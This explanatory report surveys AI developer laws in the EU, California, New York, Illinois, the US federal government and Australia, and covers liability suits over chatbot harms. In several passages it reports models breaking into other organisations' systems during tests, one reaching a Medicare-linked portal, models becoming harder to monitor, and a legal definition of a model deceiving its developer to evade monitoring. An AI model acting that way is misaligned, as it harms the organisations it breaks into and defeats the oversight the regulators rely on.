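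## What does the law now require of AI developers?

In the United States, only Illinois requires AI developers to have an independent audit of their safety practices. Most other laws on AI developers require less, and nearly all are new. California's law took effect in January 2026, the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and Australia has promised a regulator but not yet created one.

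### Four ways to regulate a developer

Suppose a developer has built a model that might help somebody make a dangerous virus. Under a disclosure law, the developer must publish its test results but can still release the model. A risk-management law requires the developer to reduce the danger, perhaps by adding filters. Under an approval system, the developer must wait for a regulator to examine the model before releasing it, as a drug company does with a new medicine. A law on particular uses regulates the laboratory or hospital that uses the model rather than the model itself.

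Disclosure is the easiest of these to write into law, because officials don't have to decide what a safe model is, but it achieves little unless somebody acts on the information. Approval offers the most protection against a model that nobody should release. But the regulator would need to understand the model about as well as its developer does, and a slow regulator would delay harmless products. China comes closest to an approval system, since firms there must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. The American, European and Australian measures described here don't require approval.

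Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier (most capable) models. Howell adds that developers can't manage these risks alone and shouldn't be expected to. The argument makes sense for the pharmacy in the warfarin example, because health regulators already supervise it. It makes less sense for a model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test, because no hospital, bank or pharmacy is using the model at that point.

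### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets rules on disclosure, risk management and uses of AI. It applies to any firm that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the firm is based. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists these firms' four basic duties, which have applied since August 2025. Firms that offer models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

| Every general-purpose model | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
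|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Give firms that build on the model the information they need | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Protect the model against theft and attack |

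The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A firm that modifies someone else's model may take on some of these duties.

#### The Code of Practice

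The Act's wording is broad, so independent experts drew up a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain how a developer can comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and lists four dangers that their developers must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

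Signing the Code is voluntary. More than 20 companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory promises a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

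#### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. The Commission can ultimately order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

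The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's consent, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent to review the company's risk report. But the office may not have enough people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

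#### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and it expected firms to have their documents ready by then. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. The start-up that made the pharmacy's app could use the last channel if a developer refused to tell it about a known fault.

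The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the copyright questions went especially to firms that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data. A firm that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

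The EU AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, even though a developer's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released.

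In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far, the Commission has not announced a fine or ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

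*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five years, up to a limit of ten, so a slow investigation would not necessarily let a firm avoid a fine. A company under investigation could see the evidence only through outside advisers.

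#### High-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules apply mainly to the firms that build or use the particular system. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Certain deployers will then have to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and send the result to a national authority.

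This delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so the EU can still ask a developer how it tested a model. But for now, it can't use the high-risk rules against an employer whose software wrongly rejects job applicants.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for SB 53, which he signed that September. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

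*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers two groups of developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have systemic risk under EU law but fall outside SB 53.

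#### What developers must publish

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the firm sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A firm that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A firm can still drop a safety promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to hold back dangerous models, as long as it discloses the change.

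Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The basic report is undemanding and covers things such as supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the firm. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in a system card. This rule would have settled the argument over when Google should have published its safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

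Firms may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a breach. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

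#### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
3. death or bodily injury resulting from a loss of control over a frontier model
4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

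A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

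The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition leaves out some very bad events. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, steals $100 million from a bank's customers. The loss is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt, so the developer need not report it unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU's Code, the same theft would probably count as serious harm to property. The warfarin patient's bleeding would not be a critical safety incident either, unless somebody could show that the developer had lost control of the model, and a wrong answer alone is hardly proof of that.

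Californians will learn little about individual AI incidents, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

#### The penalty

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

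A $1 million penalty would not stop a firm that cared only about money from skipping tests that cost $2 million, even if the state always found out. But penalties for several violations could add up, and the bad publicity might cost a firm more than the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed it in a group of state bills that had moved towards transparency and away from liability after the SB 1047 veto. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped the ban, reduced the maximum penalties and brought the rest much closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

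| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on similar thresholds to California's |
| When must they report an incident? | Without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
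| Who checks? | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue |
| What is the maximum penalty? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

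Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) reports that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a requirement that an independent third party audit a developer's safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

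Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires a yearly audit, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws. The audit could also help California, because a developer is likely to use much the same safety practices in every state. Its value will depend on the auditor. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois may repeat the conflict of interest that the Gujarat factory inspection experiment was designed to remove.

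*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares the three laws and finds that all of them centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

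### The federal government

Congress has not passed a law setting safety duties for developers of frontier models. It has spent more effort on whether to stop the states from setting them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to override state law failed later that year. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that the White House published a framework for legislation in March 2026.

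President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, threatens states with the loss of some federal funding if their AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne credits it with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or withdraw legislation. It did not stop California, New York or Illinois from legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that by June 2026 some states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings.

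Several federal proposals have appeared since:

| Proposal | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | Turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, September 2026 | Create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |
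| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, September 2026 | Put AI and advanced computing under extensive government control |
| A framework by Maria Cantwell, October 2026 | Set national rules for frontier AI |

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes the daily penalty in the Schatz–Warner bill. This penalty would change a developer's calculations because it would reach California's $1 million maximum after four days of a violation and could reach about $91 million after a year.

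The Sanders–Casar bill is the furthest from the current approach. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that firmly opposes it, says in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill contains some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation.

Discussing Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that federal rules could help both consumers and industry, but only if they replace state laws. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on reporting incidents. Congress could therefore give companies one national standard without weakening incident reporting.

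The bills before the current Congress will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Their win may improve the chances of a federal safety law, although Trump could veto one.

### Australia

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November 2026 that Australia would set compulsory safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating there, and create a regulator to enforce them. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Albanese promised "significant penalties" without giving a figure (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)).

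The plan followed OpenAI's report in September that one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government ordered a rapid review and said it accepted all 18 of the resulting recommendations. At least two were only recommendations to consider a measure, namely compulsory incident reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Albanese has since committed to compulsory reporting. Accepting the recommendation on criminal penalties does not yet mean that an executive could go to prison.

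Australia's plan, as proposed, is stronger than SB 53 because it would include both outside evaluation and a dedicated regulator, but companies don't have to do any of this yet. In July Albanese said he expected legislation on national AI standards to reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The new safeguards are unlikely to become law before then. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that ministers are also dealing with disputes over data centres, energy and copyright, any of which could slow the work.

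### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of California's approach. It starts from an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates AI too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm first.

SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. Legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later.

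For example, a developer might state in its framework that its filters block 99% of dangerous questions about viruses. An official could accept that number on trust, or could also verify it by examining or repeating the test. If the true figure turned out to be 80%, the state would learn that the developer had overstated how well its filters work, and perhaps also whether filters are a good enough safeguard for any developer.

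This is close to O'Neill's idea of well-placed trust, because it calls for evidence about a specific claim. But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or demand a company's records. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but needs some reason to suspect a breach. In Bovens's terms, developers must give an account and may face consequences, but the office that receives the account has little power to question it. The EU's law is much stronger on this point, and the Illinois audit provides some of the verification that California's law lacks.

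Singer and colleagues accept that California has more to do after SB 53. They want the state to develop better ways of evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can improve itself without human help. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Their argument doesn't depend on who employs them, but the moves show that companies, regulators and independent critics all recruit from the same small pool of experts.

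### Do firms still write their own standards?

SB 53 largely lets large developers set their own safety standards. It requires them to follow their own frameworks, but lets them decide how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. If one firm promises eight weeks of testing and stops after six, while another promises one week and completes it, only the first has broken the law, even though it tested its model six times as long. This gives both firms a reason to promise less the next year.

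ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint, quoting the California experts' report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". Britain's CMA made the same point about its own principles. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* views the same facts more favorably, since much of SB 53 writes into law what the big companies already said they did, which at least keeps competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less.

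SB 53 improves on the voluntary commitments. Nobody could fine the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and then didn't, but a large developer that ignores SB 53 can be taken to court. The law also makes it risky to exaggerate, because a misleading statement about safety is itself a violation. But it sets no minimum standard, so a firm can legally adopt a weak framework as long as it follows it.

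The EU leaves firms less freedom, since the Code names the dangers they must examine and the AI Office can disagree with their conclusions. Developers still decide first how much risk is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check figures such as computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

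A legislature could reduce the problem without writing detailed technical rules. For instance, it could require every developer to test for the same short list of dangers and let a regulator reject frameworks that are plainly too weak. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise a weak framework, which is a good reason to build up the evaluation bodies that Singer and colleagues recommend before giving them the power to reject frameworks.

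### Do these laws burden innovation?

The R Street Institute put New York's RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of the state policies it considers worst. Londono argues more specifically that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A company that has to report the same event to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU perhaps within five days needs lawyers to work out which definitions apply, and that legal work doesn't make the model any safer.

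This cost is probably small for the largest companies. SB 53's main duties apply to firms with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power, and these firms already publish frameworks and system cards. Start-ups that build on someone else's model and universities with small models are mostly outside its scope. The three main state laws are also similar, so a developer can probably use one framework for all of them with minor changes.

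The figures used to argue that state AI laws form a patchwork can also mislead. The Institute for Family Studies counts 276 state laws connected with AI, but very few concern the safety practices of frontier developers. The count includes budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated images of child abuse.

There is better evidence of a drawback in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or not released them there at all. A delay can deprive a European hospital or business of a useful tool. But the AI Act isn't necessarily the cause. The UK has no equivalent law, and privacy rules, competition rules or a shortage of computing power could also delay a release.

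A threshold based on computing power keeps the burden low but can miss a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that more efficient training methods had produced smaller models with worrying abilities. If the same ability takes half as much computing power each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is half of California's threshold. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, though only the legislature can change them.

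## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Fines under laws such as SB 53 go to the state, so they don't compensate an injured person. The patient whose pharmacy app told her she could take ibuprofen with warfarin would have to sue or persuade one of the firms to settle. She could rely on negligence, product liability or consumer protection law, and each requires her to prove something different.

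### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a firm owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused an injury it could have foreseen. Her case against the pharmacy is fairly strong, because it dropped its pharmacist's checks to save money. Her case against the health-software firm is harder to prove, because she would need the firm's records to learn that its fine-tuning had made the model worse, and would then have to show that the fine-tuning caused this particular answer.

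Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so proving that fine-tuning caused a harm may depend on how often each version of the model gives the dangerous answer. Suppose an expert asks each version the plaintiff's question 100 times, and the original gives the dangerous answer 10 times while the fine-tuned model gives it 30 times. The fine-tuning then accounts for 20 of the 30 dangerous answers, or two-thirds, so it more likely than not caused the one the plaintiff received. If the original model had given the dangerous answer 20 times, the fine-tuning would account for only a third, and the argument would fail. Courts have used similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals. The expert would need preserved copies of both versions to run the test.

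Firms can also deny that they could have foreseen the harm. A woman alleges in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is much stronger if the gunman asked ordinary questions than if he described his plan.

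### Product liability

Under product liability, the patient must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her bleeding. In principle, she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In an American court, she could argue that the app lacked an adequate warning, or that a safer design was available because the start-up could have linked the app to a database of drug interactions.

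But a court may not accept that an AI system is a product. Judges developed product liability rules for goods such as cars and power tools, and they have often treated software as a service and advice as information. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book were not a product. An AI company would want its chatbot's answers treated like the ideas in that book, while an injured user would argue that the software that produced them is a product.

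### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law is mainly about what a firm told its customers, so nobody has to explain what happened inside the model. If the pharmacy had advertised its app as "checked by pharmacists", the patient could show that this was false. She would usually also have to show that she relied on the claim and suffered a loss. A state can often sue without identifying a victim. Vague claims are harder to challenge, because a court may dismiss "we care about your safety" as ordinary sales talk.

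### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on chatbot harm came from a case over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Courthouse News reported that her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices.

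According to a case summary by Quimbee, a legal study site, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech and, as a fallback, that the app was a service and not a product. It cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, dismissing only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the output was speech. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) quotes her as saying that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by" a language model are speech. LegalReader noted that the company could still argue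 that its users had a right to receive speech.

She also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and given its developer access to essential computing infrastructure. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app. According to Futurism, the product liability claims could also go ahead against the founders personally. If other courts followed this reasoning, the patient on warfarin could sue the general model's developer, as an injured driver can sue the maker of a faulty brake.

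The judge ruled at an early stage of the case, when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she could not consider whether Google or Character.AI had dealt with a concern that arose at Google in 2021. Evidence that they had done so might later have undermined her inference that Google knew the product was defective.

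Free-speech advocates disliked the decision. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. They have a point, because people use chatbots to get information and ideas, and a state that punished a chatbot's political opinions would be censoring speech. But requiring an app to check its users' ages doesn't punish any opinion, so the judge's distinction between design and ideas is sensible. It will be harder to apply when the alleged defect is the chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user says.

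Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Few terms are public, according to Legal Newsline. Garcia may have received a large payment, but no jury decided whether the app was defective, and the companies did not have to explain themselves at trial.

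### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn users of the danger, been negligent, and broken California's unfair competition law. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If that is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

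That November, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that it had not caused his death. Causation is often difficult to prove in such cases because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act for which others are not liable, with some exceptions. Neither the Raines' case nor any other lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict.

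Many more families have sued since. A suit in June 2026 blamed ChatGPT's design for a daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On 14 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits in San Francisco, adding to the dozen they had already filed (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California's courts have grouped many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, which should prevent judges in different counties from ruling differently on the same question.

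Some of the claims resemble the warfarin case. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will probably have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the clot. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The licensing claim is a clever way around the argument about speech, because states can require doctors to have a licence even though their advice also consists of words.

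#### The states' suits

Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, and California has brought its own suit, which includes a public nuisance claim. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

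The states say OpenAI gave a false appearance of safety. As evidence, they cite its largely abandoned non-profit status, the age ratings it chose for its app, and a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it did not keep. A voluntary promise that nobody could enforce when OpenAI made it may therefore become evidence that the company misled consumers. That would make broken promises more expensive, but it would also give cautious lawyers a reason to advise AI companies to promise less.

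The states still have to prove these allegations, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. The states have some reason for confidence, because in August Meta settled similar claims about teenagers and social media.

### Europe's new rules

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It deals with several of the problems that American claimants face:

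| Problem for the claimant | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Software may not count as a product | Software is a product, including AI, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| The company holds the evidence | Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses |
| The technology is too complex to explain | If proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it unless the company proves otherwise |
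| The fault came from an update | The company remains liable for updates it controls, and for failing to supply security updates |
| Several firms contributed | Each liable firm owes the victim full compensation, and a contract can't remove her claim |

If the patient on warfarin lived in France, her screenshots and hospital notes would probably make her claim plausible. She could then ask for the start-up's test results. She could also sue the pharmacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault.

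The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone, so the bank customer could not use it to recover her £400. As ActuIA points out, JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive would not help them either.

The patient might still lose if a court accepts the pharmacy's argument that its app merely gave bad information. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information. The patient could reply that the fault was in the software. She has the better argument, because the app generated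 an answer to her own question, but courts have not yet decided the issue.

A company can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed this defence. AI developers may well rely on this defence, since their models often behave in ways that surprise them.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill a year before the deadline. If a country is late, people injured there can't sue a company under the directive, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. They would have to rely on the old law, which courts would interpret as far as possible to fit the new one, and perhaps seek compensation from the state for the delay. In Britain, which is outside the EU, courts still apply a 1987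 Act written mainly for physical goods.

#### The directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that require victims to prove fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped people who had lost money or suffered discrimination, harms that the product liability rules don't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

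In October 2026, European lawmakers argued about reviving the EU's withdrawn AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

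The EU has plenty of rules on AI, as Kokalari says, but the AI Act was written for regulators, and a fine under it would not compensate victims. The product liability rules do more for victims, though they may not help a company if a model damages its computers during testing, before the model is on the market. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

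### How liability affects safety

The prospect of paying compensation can also make a firm more careful beforehand. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is:

*(0.02 − 0.01) × $500 million = $5 million*

The safeguard is therefore worth buying. But some victims never sue, some can't prove their case and others settle for less than they lost. If the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the loss, the safeguard would save it $1 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer won't buy it. Buying it makes financial sense only if the developer expects to bear at least 40% of the loss.

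| What the developer expects | What the safeguard saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| To pay the whole loss | $5 million | Yes |
| To pay a fifth of the loss | $1 million | No |
| To owe the whole loss, but with only $50 million to pay it | $0.5 million | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $5 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | Nothing | No |
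| To pay a fifth of the loss, plus a certain fine of $4 million for going without the safeguard | $5 million | Yes |

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. It therefore has reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard that would prevent an expected loss of $5 million. Negligence should in theory lead to the same decision, because a court would call the firm careless for refusing to spend the money. But the court would first have to learn that the safeguard existed. Under strict liability, it doesn't need to know this, although victims still have to prove that the product harmed them.

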